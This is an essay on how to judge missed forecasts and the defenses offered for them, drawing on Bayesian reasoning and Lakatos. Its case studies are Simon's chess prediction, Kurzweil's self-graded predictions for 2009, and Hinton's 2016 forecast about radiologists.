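A close call can be used as evidence only if there is a way to measure how close it was. For the 1995 Quebec referendum, the obvious measure was the share of the vote. One analyst might have expected 52 percent for sovereignty and a rival 45 percent, each with a standard deviation of 3 points on a bell curve. The actual share was 49.4 percent.

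Suppose an onlooker starts with 50 percent confidence in each analyst's view. The first analyst had given defeat a 25 percent chance and her rival had given it 95 percent, so if the onlooker looks only at who won, confidence in her view should fall to about 21 percent. But the actual share of 49.4 percent was 2.6 points from her estimate and 4.4 points from her rival's. On the two bell curves, that share was about twice as probable on her view as on his, so confidence in her view should rise to about 67 percent. She was wrong about the winner, but her claim to have been almost right is sound, and it makes her view more credible than it was before the vote, which an appeal to a shock could not do.

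The forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand because a failed event can look close in so many ways. A Soviet specialist could judge how close the coup came to succeeding by how many army units obeyed the plotters, how long they held Moscow, or how near they came to arresting Boris Yeltsin. If each of ten independent measures has a one in five chance of making an unlikely event look close, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will.

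You can judge a claim of bad luck only over many forecasts. If a forecaster gave ten events a 70 percent chance each and four or fewer happened, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a forecaster whose 70 percent estimates were accurate would do that badly less than 5 percent of the time. But ten forecasts are still not many, and a forecaster whose "70 percent" events really happen half the time has a 17 percent chance of seven or more of the ten happening.

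These figures also assume that the forecasts are independent. If all ten depended on computer chips becoming cheaper, one surprise about chips could make them all wrong, and the ten misses would be little more informative than one.

Even when the bad-luck defense is true, it protects the forecaster's reputation more than her view. The fall in the fast view's probability from 50 to 25 percent already assumes that her 70 percent forecast accurately reflected that view. A second independent miss with the same probabilities would lower it to 10 percent, and a third to below 4 percent.

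### Four tests

Forecasters rarely give enough numbers for calculations like these. Four questions can be asked of any defense without them:

1. Did the forecaster state the reservation before the date?
2. Would she accept the same defense from a rival?
3. Did she change any probability after the miss?
4. Does her repaired view make a new prediction with a date?

A reservation stated in advance counts for more than one offered after a miss, when a forecaster can always find something to blame. Forecasters can find such reservations beforehand by imagining that the date has passed and the forecast has failed, then writing down the most likely reasons. Commentators have little incentive to do this. Gardner and Tetlock argue that a famous commentator who agrees to have her forecasts openly scored will probably do no better than her own readers and somewhat worse than a simple extrapolation,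 so she is better off making predictions that sound bold but are too vague or too conditional to fail. A defense can still be justified without an advance reservation, because nobody can list every surprise. If the surprise was real, it is better to ask whether it was independent of the theory.

The question about rivals applies to successes as well as misses. If an unexpected shock excuses a forecaster whose predicted event didn't happen, an unexpected windfall should take some credit away from a forecaster whose predicted event did. This weakens the unpredictability defense most. A forecaster who says nobody can predict when the public will adopt a new machine excuses all her rivals' misses too, and gives up credit for any such predictions she got right.

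After a surprising miss, a forecaster has to change at least one probability, though not necessarily the probability of her theory. If she blames an auxiliary assumption, she should trust that assumption less wherever else she uses it. For example, if the taxi forecaster says she was too optimistic about licenses, she should also lower her forecast for driverless trucks in the same state. If she doesn't, she probably hasn't taken her own explanation seriously.

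The demand for a new prediction has the longest history, since philosophers of science use a similar one to judge theories that have failed.

### Lakatos on repairing a theory

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programmes, which are series of theories with a shared hard core. When a prediction fails, a programme's supporters keep the hard core and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which he called the protective belt. Lakatos (1973) said in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, that all theories are "born refuted", because each has failures that its supporters cannot yet explain. He therefore accepted that scientists rescue theories, and judged a rescue by whether the revised theory predicted anything new.

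The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out Lakatos's definitions of progressive and degenerating research programmes. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the previous version nor any rival predicts. It is empirically progressive if some of these new predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it does not.

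This helps explain the case of Le Verrier, who reasoned the same way about Uranus and Mercury but was right only about Uranus. Both times he proposed an unknown planet that other astronomers could look for, so both repairs were theoretically progressive. Only the first was empirically progressive, because astronomers found that planet but not the second. He did nothing wrong in proposing the second planet, since no one could tell the two cases apart until astronomers had searched for it.

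Lakatos used Marxism as his example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer in absolute terms and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When living standards rose and the revolution came in industrially backward Russia, Marxists explained both. Lakatos complained that these explanations were "cooked up after the event" and led to no successful new predictions.

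If the taxi forecaster now says "give it until 2029", she has at least given a date, unlike the Canada specialists who said "it will still happen", but she has only extended her old prediction by four years. Suppose instead that she blames the state for refusing to license the cars. If that is the real reason, driverless taxis should outnumber ordinary ones by 2027 in similar cities whose states did license them. Her rival does not expect this, so we can find out who is right without waiting for her own state to grant licenses. A prediction that her rival shares, such as that there will be more driverless taxis next year than this year, would not help her, because the likelihood ratio would be close to one whatever happened.

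The new prediction can also concern a fact that is already known. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts as new if nobody designed the core of the theory to explain it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before Einstein, but he developed his theory to solve other problems, so its explanation of the orbit counts as evidence for it. Similarly, a forecaster can support her repaired view with old facts, as long as she did not design the repair to explain them.

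### Bold theories that are usually wrong

The main objection is that people who applied such tests strictly would discard bold theories that are often wrong but occasionally very valuable. Gardner and Tetlock find this a more plausible defense of hedgehogs than Cochrane's, but they add that the occasional spectacular success comes with many false alarms.

Lakatos said that critics should be lenient with young research programmes, which can take decades to succeed. His own circle once judged a programme too early. With his encouragement, Peter Urbach argued that explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme, at least compared with explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next in the same populations. Heredity could not explain that rise, and the environmental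 programme became the stronger of the two.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, also a philosopher of science, argued that this kind of case poses a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, the standard forbids nothing and hardly differs from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that his standard was for appraising programmes and did not tell scientists what to work on. He said they could stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left no developed answer to the objection that such a standard has no practical force.

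Forecasters have a better answer, because they can state a probability. The four tests limit how confident a forecaster may be, but she can keep working on a theory she thinks has a 10 percent chance of being true. Others can also have good reason to listen to her. If ignoring a true warning does nine times as much harm as heeding a false one, it makes sense to heed any warning with more than a 10 percent chance of being true. She can then use the right-mistake defense, provided she said 10 percent and not 70. As Gardner and Tetlock say, weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed disaster is a value judgment, and no test of accuracy can settle it.

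Bold theories also fare better under Bayes' theorem than the objection suggests. Suppose a bold theorist gives each of five surprising events a 20 percent chance, while the conventional view gives each 2 percent, and one of the five happens. An onlooker who began with 50 percent confidence in the bold theory should multiply its odds by 0.8 / 0.98 for each of the four misses and by 0.2 / 0.02 for the hit, which raises her confidence to about 82 percent. If the theorist had instead given each event a 90 percent chance, the same results would lower the onlooker's confidence to about half of one percent.

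## Predictions that came true late: Simon's chess champion and Kurzweil's list for 2009

When a forecaster says "it will still happen" about a missed prediction, usually nobody can check the claim at the time, but in two well-known cases people now can. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and one beat the champion in 1997. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 and later counted some of those that came true late as "essentially correct".

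### The chess forecast

Simon made the forecast in a talk he wrote with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs, and the journal *Operations Research* printed it in early 1958. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon predicted that a computer would become "the world's chess champion" within ten years, as long as the rules allowed computers to compete. In the same ten years, he expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

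Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967. That year Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered ordinary tournaments and played like an average club player, far below a world champion. The rules had let it compete, so Simon's reservation about the rules doesn't excuse the miss.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. On a strict reading this did not fulfil the forecast, because the match was not for the official title, which is open only to people. But Simon had allowed for such a rule, and few would deny that he had in mind a machine that beats the best human player. On that reading, the forecast came true about thirty years late.

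The other three forecasts are harder to grade. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved a conjecture in algebra that had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s, though people, not the program, had posed the problem. Critics had to accept the music, but Simon did not say which critics or how many. He mentioned in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. Most theories in psychology are still stated in words.

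### What Simon said afterwards

In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess forecast. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He wrote that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn.

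Simon claimed both that his predictions had succeeded and that they were reasonable on the evidence of 1957. The first claim is true only if the dates don't count. The second could be true even if all four predictions had failed, but the evidence was thin. Simon had warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and the computers he mentioned could handle only the rudiments of chess. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later built chess programs, recalls in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess.

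Simon's best-known reply was that his error was small. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, writes that Simon felt vindicated by Deep Blue and was quick to point out that thirty years instead of ten is a rather small error factor. The thirty should be forty, because the forecast allowed ten years and Deep Blue's win came thirty years after that deadline. The error factor is therefore four, the figure that the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* attributes to Simon.

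Measuring the error as a ratio makes some sense, because when nobody knows whether a problem will take five years or five hundred, a forecaster who comes within a factor of four has done fairly well. But a factor of four in either direction stretches "ten years" to anything from two and a half years to forty, or from 1960 to 1997. Nobody who heard Simon say "within ten years" would have taken him to mean that. The error also looks much larger when measured in computing power. If computers double in power every two years, thirty years is fifteen doublings, so the computers of 1997 were about 33,000 times as powerful as those of 1967.

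In these replies, no one blamed an outside event or other people's lack of effort. Simon kept both the forecast and the theory behind it, so it matters how Deep Blue won.

### How Deep Blue won

The talk contrasted algorithms, which work through a problem by a systematic procedure, with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that pick out the few possibilities worth considering. Simon believed that people solve most problems with heuristics, and his chess programs followed this theory. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* describes them as models of highly selective, humanlike search, in contrast to stronger programs that relied on massive computing power. One of them, MATER, looked for checkmates by first examining the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies (Simon, 1973).

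Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata wrote in an article that Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for a move, while a person almost certainly considers no more than 1,000 lines of play. The machine therefore looked at around 18 million times as many possibilities as a person.

Even so, in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata argued that chess knowledge deserved much of the credit. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, and IBM doubled its speed before the second match. Each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplied the work by the number of continuations the machine had to consider, on average four or five. With four continuations, doubling the speed therefore added only log 2 / log 4, or half a ply, to the search depth, and with five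 it added slightly less. Yet every grandmaster who watched saw a great change in the machine's play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from knowledge: a large library of openings, better evaluation of positions, and an ability to weigh the pieces differently in different kinds of position.

The argument is sound, but it explains only why the machine improved between the two matches, not how it became good enough to play Kasparov. Without its enormous search, it would almost certainly have lost badly. Yasser Seirawan, the American grandmaster who wrote the other half of the piece, credited "brute calculating ability". He had expected Kasparov to win easily and thought Kasparov had prepared poorly, but he also said that a human defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007. According to Gobet, Simon too was disappointed that brute force had succeeded.

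This matters because Simon cared less about chess than about showing that computers could handle what he called ill-structured problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where the goal is vague and no systematic procedure exists. A program that beat Kasparov with a few well-chosen rules of thumb would have been good evidence that similar programs could do such work. A victory by fast search is much weaker evidence, because that method depends on scoring billions of options, and nobody can do that for sick-leave policies.

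A later program came closer to the selective search Simon had described. He and Munakata had urged programmers to build machines that learned from published games and from their own analyses, and expected pattern recognition gradually to replace brute force. In 2017 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions. But AlphaZero still examined tens of thousands of positions a second, and it learned its judgment from millions of games instead of getting rules of thumb from a programmer.

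Kurzweil got much closer to the date. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. He expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, which is a much better description of how Deep Blue became possible.

### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil argues that the price and capacity of information technology improve along smooth exponential curves, regardless of wars or recessions. He calls this theory the law of accelerating returns, and in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he used it to predict life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

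In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 of them (78 percent) entirely correct, 12 (8 percent) essentially correct, 17 (12 percent) partially correct, and 3 (2 percent) wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him 127, or 86 percent. Luu notes in *futurist predictions* that this figure is often repeated by others, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who explained "essentially correct" as off by a year or two.

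Kurzweil raised his score by eight points by counting late predictions, which had not come true yet but which he described as likely to within the next year or two. He justified this by saying that the book had specified its predictions by decade, not by year. That is a fair description of a book that jumps from 2009 to 2019, but he didn't say how late a prediction could be before it counted as wrong.

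The total also depends on how one divides the text. In an earlier self-assessment of the same book, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions instead of 147. He called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which together make 94 percent.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the book's text about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the web forums Less Wrong and Reddit to grade them. Eighteen people signed up, and nine submitted ratings. As he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* (2013), he gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order. The volunteers rated statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Together they produced 531 ratings, with one person grading all 172 statements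 and another only 10.

Before the assessment began, Armstrong decided to count a statement as true if it held by 2011. He allowed the two extra years because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. He told assessors to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it, which rules out predictions whose meaning became clear only afterwards. He also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt for ambiguous wording or mark him down for stating the obvious.

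Volunteers on a site called Youtopia graded the same statements in parallel, choosing which ones to work on. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, with 34 assessors making 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot reported that the assessors called 12 percent of the statements true and another 12 percent weakly true. The results for 2009 come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

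| Target year and grader | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partially correct) |
| 2009, Armstrong's nine assessors | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 | 24% | about two thirds |

Lateness explains little of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil's score and the nine assessors', because they had already given him two extra years. They mostly disagreed with him about what his words meant or how widespread the technology was.

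The volunteers' figures are not precise either. The two groups that graded the 2009 list differ by 12 points on nearly the same statements. On the 2019 list, which was rated on a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation among assessors averaged 0.97 per statement, so a typical assessor was about one step away from the average. It reached 1.7, close to the maximum of 2, for the statement that computers would be so common that not having one would rarely be a problem for a student. All the assessors agreed on only five statements, mostly about virtual reality and simulated touch, and they rated all five false.

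Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* raised other objections. If three predictions depend on a fourth that is false, Kurzweil might count one error where Armstrong counts four. Splitting predictions into separate statements could also help Kurzweil. One reader had marked it false that "intelligent roads" were in use for long-distance travel, but true that local roads were still conventional, so Kurzweil got a point for something almost anyone would have guessed. Assessors may also have been unaware of technology that already existed. The biggest gap is that nobody graded another forecaster's comparable list from 1999. Armstrong thought even 30 percent accuracy was much better than chance, since the statements were often quite specific. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh found Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate in *The errors, insights and lessons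 of famous AI predictions* (2014).

### Five predictions under three rules

Grading the same predictions under three rules can separate lateness from loose wording. Under the strict rule below, a prediction passes if it was true at the end of 2009, in the sense a reader in 1999 would probably have understood. The grace rule keeps that meaning but extends the deadline to the end of 2011, as Armstrong did. The loose rule keeps the 2009 deadline but uses the broadest meaning the wording allows.

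| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict | Strict | Grace | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Correct | False | False | True |
| Computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry | Correct | False | False | True |
| People typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Essentially correct | False | False | True |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | Defended as true | False | Arguable | True |
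| A top supercomputer performs 20 petaflops | Off by a few years | False | False | False |

At most one of the five predictions counts as correct with the extra two years, but four do with the broader meanings. To defend his prediction about keyboards, Kurzweil counts music players and cameras as portable computers. He says the full passage shows he meant devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, but an ordinary camera in 2009 did none of these. For computers in clothing, he cites phones in shirt pockets and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. To get close to a dozen computers per person, he includes the printer on the desk and adds that processors with several cores will soon bring the total above twelve. He redefines his terms in all three cases, though he labels only one of the predictions as less than fully correct.

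Some of these predictions came closer to the truth later. Watches and rings containing computers became common consumer products, though shirts containing them did not. Speech translation is the most debatable case. Kurzweil acknowledges that no translating telephone was on sale as of June 2009, but several phone apps came out over the next few months, and one quickly became the most popular iPhone app in Japan. Whether such apps were then "commonly used" depends on how many users the phrase requires. A reader of Armstrong's results wrote in 2020 that people had begun using them in ordinary conversation only within the previous few years.

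The supercomputer prediction is the clearest case of a timing error because a petaflop is a fixed unit, a million billion operations per second. In 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of the predicted 20 petaflops. One critic had called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". But Kurzweil had good grounds for the defense that it would still happen, and soon. Supercomputers were improving quickly and steadily, and IBM was already building Sequoia, which reached a peak speed of 20 petaflops in 2012.

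### What late arrival is evidence for

Kurzweil's main argument for giving credit to late predictions is that his critics would be much further off. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. They put up $20,000 between them. If a computer failed in 2029 but passed in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the bet. But he argues that the future would still be the one he had described, because critics like Kapor think that his date is off by centuries or that a computer will never pass.

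Bayes' theorem supports Simon on this point, but only against those critics. Imagine an onlooker in 1957 who gives equal chances to three views of computer chess: a machine will beat the champion within about ten years, it will take several decades, or it will never happen. Suppose the chance of the event first happening between 1988 and 1997 is 2 percent under the fast view and 20 percent under the slow view. Deep Blue's victory rules out the third view. The probability of the fast view falls from 33 percent to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 percent, and that of the slow view rises to about 91 percent. Simon was right that a machine could do it, and anyone who had said it was impossible was wrong, but most of the credit should go to whoever said "several decades".

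A prediction that comes true is also weak evidence for the forecaster's theory if something else caused the event. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computer chips would commonly use carbon nanotubes and that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, would do much of the world's computing. Neural networks did spread widely, but they ran on silicon. Two more of his predictions for 2019 briefly came true a year late, when the pandemic moved most classes and meetings online for reasons unrelated to better technology.

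Many of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they become true, so his score will tend to rise with time whether or not his theory is right. Testing the claim that he is merely early requires saying how early. Some readers of the 2019 grading thought that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If that is right, he may be ten years early on everything, in which case the 2019 list should be mostly true by 2029. Or everything may take twice as long as he expects, in which case the 2019 list should be mostly true by 2039. One reader gave the first possibility a 15 percent chance and the second 25 percent. Armstrong expected neither, and thought it more likely that some predictions were right, some premature and some wrong.

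## Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would overtake radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made his best-known forecast at a machine learning conference in Toronto in November 2016. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better" than they do, because it would "get a lot more experience". (Deep learning means training large neural networks on many examples.) Then he added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

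The five years ended in November 2021 and the ten in November 2026. Hinton gave no probability, but "completely obvious" suggests he was nearly certain about the five years and mentioned ten as an outside possibility. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other prominent AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

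### Three claims in one remark

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows from the prediction only if the job disappears when AI takes over the task, an assumption Hinton left unstated.

Hinton did not give a resolution criterion, so other people have had to supply one. In the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a commenter proposed before the date that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, legal requirements aside. This runs the claims together. Separate criteria could be:

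- Accuracy: on a representative sample of ordinary scans, an AI system makes fewer errors than qualified radiologists who read the same scans.
- Replacement: hospitals employ far fewer radiologists than in 2016, say half as many.
- Advice: doctors who began training in 2017 cannot find enough work once they qualify. In the United States radiology training takes five years after medical school, so the first of them qualified in 2022.

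### Jobs, training places and pay

AI had not replaced radiologists by either date. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One large hospital may not be typical, but the American College of Radiology also expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over the next 30 years.

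The number of training places has grown too. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Most of these start in the second year after medical school, but some start in the first. The radiology news site AuntMinnie lists 132 first-year places in 2022, 151 in 2025 (AuntMinnie, 2025) and 156 in 2026 (AuntMinnie, 2026). Programs filled all the first-year places in 2022 but only 148, or 95 percent, in 2026. The eight empty places could be a first sign of waning interest, but the number is small.

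Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher average of $571,000. By either figure, doctors who went into radiology despite Hinton's advice have been well paid. In late November 2026, just after the ten years in Hinton's forecast ended, Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, described radiologists as still in demand, although the shortage he measures is of the technologists who operate the scanners.

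### Whether AI reads scans better

The accuracy claim is harder to settle, because radiologists read many kinds of scan and AI is much better at some than at others.

A test close to the five-year date used part of the exam that British radiologists must pass to practice independently. Candidates get 35 minutes to read 30 X-rays and need at least 27 right. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, researchers gave ten mock versions to a commercial AI program and to 26 radiologists who had recently passed the real exam. Counting only the images it could process, the program averaged about 80 percent and passed two of the ten. The radiologists averaged about 85 percent and typically passed four. On this test, Hinton's forecast was wrong at five years, but not by much.

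The gap was much wider in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which compared radiologists with five general-purpose AI models on 50 cases chosen to be difficult, drawn from several kinds of scan. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. But developers have since released stronger models, and the scores of general-purpose models on hard cases are weak evidence of how a program built for one kind of scan would do on ordinary patients.

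Specialized programs do better. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that on emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and muscles, AI is about as good as a general radiologist but worse than an expert in the area. Some of the best results come from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read each scan in the control group, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI program sent the riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. This is strong evidence that AI helps, but a radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test whether AI does better alone.

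The number of AI products on the market doesn't settle the question either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI medical devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and 76 percent of them, or about 1,200, were for radiology. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 radiology devices in December 2025. But AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices listed by the end of 2025 went through a streamlined process called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, not that it outperforms a radiologist.

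So the accuracy claim was probably wrong for 2021. It may be true of some kinds of scan in 2026, but none of this evidence shows that AI is more accurate across the whole range of scans that radiologists read.

### From a task to a job

Even if Hinton had been right about accuracy, radiologists might have kept most of their work. Mousa reports that they spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and check whether a patient is getting the right scan.

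The number of radiologists a hospital needs is roughly proportional to the number of scans times the hours a radiologist spends on each. If AI did all the diagnosis and nothing else changed, the hours per scan would fall by a third, and so would the number of radiologists needed. If the number of scans then rose by half, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before (1.5 × ⅔ = 1).

In practice AI saves less than a third, because someone has to check its work. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine that even a program that is more reliable than people on average will make some mistakes that they would not. Most programs also look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Mousa adds that manufacturers need new approval when they retrain a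 model, and that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients. European Union law requires human supervision, so AI could not fully replace radiologists there, however accurate it became.

Gans finds the survival of radiologists reassuring for other workers, because radiology seemed clearly at risk. But radiologists still do most of the reading of scans themselves, so their experience shows that automating a task can take a long time. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to workers after the task is automated.

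### What Hinton has said since

Hinton began to qualify his forecast in 2017, when he told *The New Yorker* that radiologists would move from perceptual to more cognitive work. He gave fuller replies after the five years had passed. The first was a May 2025 email to *The New York Times*, and the blog New Savanna (2025) quotes the newspaper's summary of it. He returned to the subject that July in a public conversation, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and in January 2026 on the BBC, as summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). His longest reply is in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026).

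| Date | Reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | He spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis | Redefinition, with some concession |
| May 2025 | He was wrong on timing but not on direction | Off on timing |
| July 2025 | "I was wrong by about a factor of three" | Off on timing |
| January 2026 | "off by a factor of two or so, maybe even a factor of three" | Off on timing |
| June 2026 | "I didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do" | Plain concession |
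| June 2026 | Cheaper reading leads to more scans, so "that aspect of the prediction was wrong" | Plain concession |
| June 2026 | "I was way early because I didn't understand enough" | Off on timing, with concession |

The recording only partly supports the narrower interpretation. Hinton's reason, that deep learning would get more experience, applies much better to reading images than to counseling patients. But his coyote comparison and his advice to stop training radiologists make sense only if radiologists were about to lose most of their work. If hospitals would still need radiologists for everything else, someone would still have to train them.

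In June 2026 Hinton also said that he had not thought of his remark as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". The version that became famous is a video of him speaking on stage at a conference. He had probably made the remark at a hospital as well, since he mentions in the video that it "didn't go down too well" there.

His estimates of how late he was are hard to test because they leave the prediction without a deadline. In July 2025, his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, suggested that three times five years would put the new date in 2031. Hinton candidly answered that he did not mean exactly three, and that he would be foolish to say so after having been so wrong once.

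The event he predicts has also changed. In 2016 he said that AI would "do better" than radiologists. In July 2025 he said he had expected AI to interpret most images within about five years, with radiologists "just checking up on them". He blamed the delay partly on "the conservativeness of the medical profession". Doctors' caution can delay the use of an accurate program but cannot make it less accurate, so it explains the missed forecast about use but not the one about performance.

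Their caution was foreseeable. In 2018, two years after the forecast and three years before its first date, Hinton and David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto, published companion articles urging doctors to take up deep learning. In an interview about the articles, the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Naylor warned of "an enormous amount of inertia in the system that could slow down adoption".

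Hinton's June 2026 concessions are better because they identify the faulty step in his reasoning. He said he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, had made much the same point in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology.

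Hinton's point about demand is weaker as an account of the past decade. He argues that health care is "elastic", meaning that people use much more of it when it gets cheaper. If the radiologist's reading makes up a fifth of the price of a scan and AI makes it free, the number of scans would have to rise by half in response to a 20 percent price cut to keep every radiologist employed. Health economists usually find a much weaker response. Where patients are waiting for scans, faster reading could increase the number of scans without any change in price. But radiologists still do most of the reading, so AI can't be the main reason that demand for them has grown. Radiologists in Spain also cite an aging population and more complex tests.

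One test of a sincere repair was whether Hinton applied the lesson elsewhere, and he has done so only partly. Asked whether there will be fewer radiologists, he now says, "I don't know for sure." In the same interview he said of call center workers that "AI will replace all of them", because demand for their work is less elastic. The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple questions say their staff now spend longer on the calls that need a person. Hinton had considered demand this time, but he again drew a conclusion about the whole job from one task, answering questions.

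### The direction and the advice

The best case for Hinton is that he saw early where the field was going. Radiology now accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices on the FDA's list, and MASAI suggests that AI can take over much of the routine reading in breast screening. Hinton understated the growth in June 2026, when he put the number of approved systems for interpreting scans at around a hundred. Anyone who said in 2016 that AI would be useless in radiology was more wrong than he was. But someone who expected AI to become a common tool while radiologists kept their jobs would have predicted the same growth in devices, so that growth is little reason to prefer Hinton's view.

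The case against Hinton rests mostly on his advice to stop training radiologists. If American programs had stopped admitting trainees in 2017, the country would have lost the five classes that qualified from 2022 to 2026. Each class has about 1,000 doctors, so a workforce of fewer than 40,000 would have lost about 5,000 radiologists, and hospitals already struggle to fill vacancies.

The programs ignored him, so the actual harm was far smaller. Some students may have listened. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Advice to stop training radiologists calls for more confidence than the forecast behind it, because training too few is harder to undo than training too many. A hospital with too many radiologists can stop hiring, but if programs had closed in 2017 and reopened in 2027, the first new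 radiologists would not qualify until 2032.

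## Dario Amodei on AI-written code and Elon Musk on AGI

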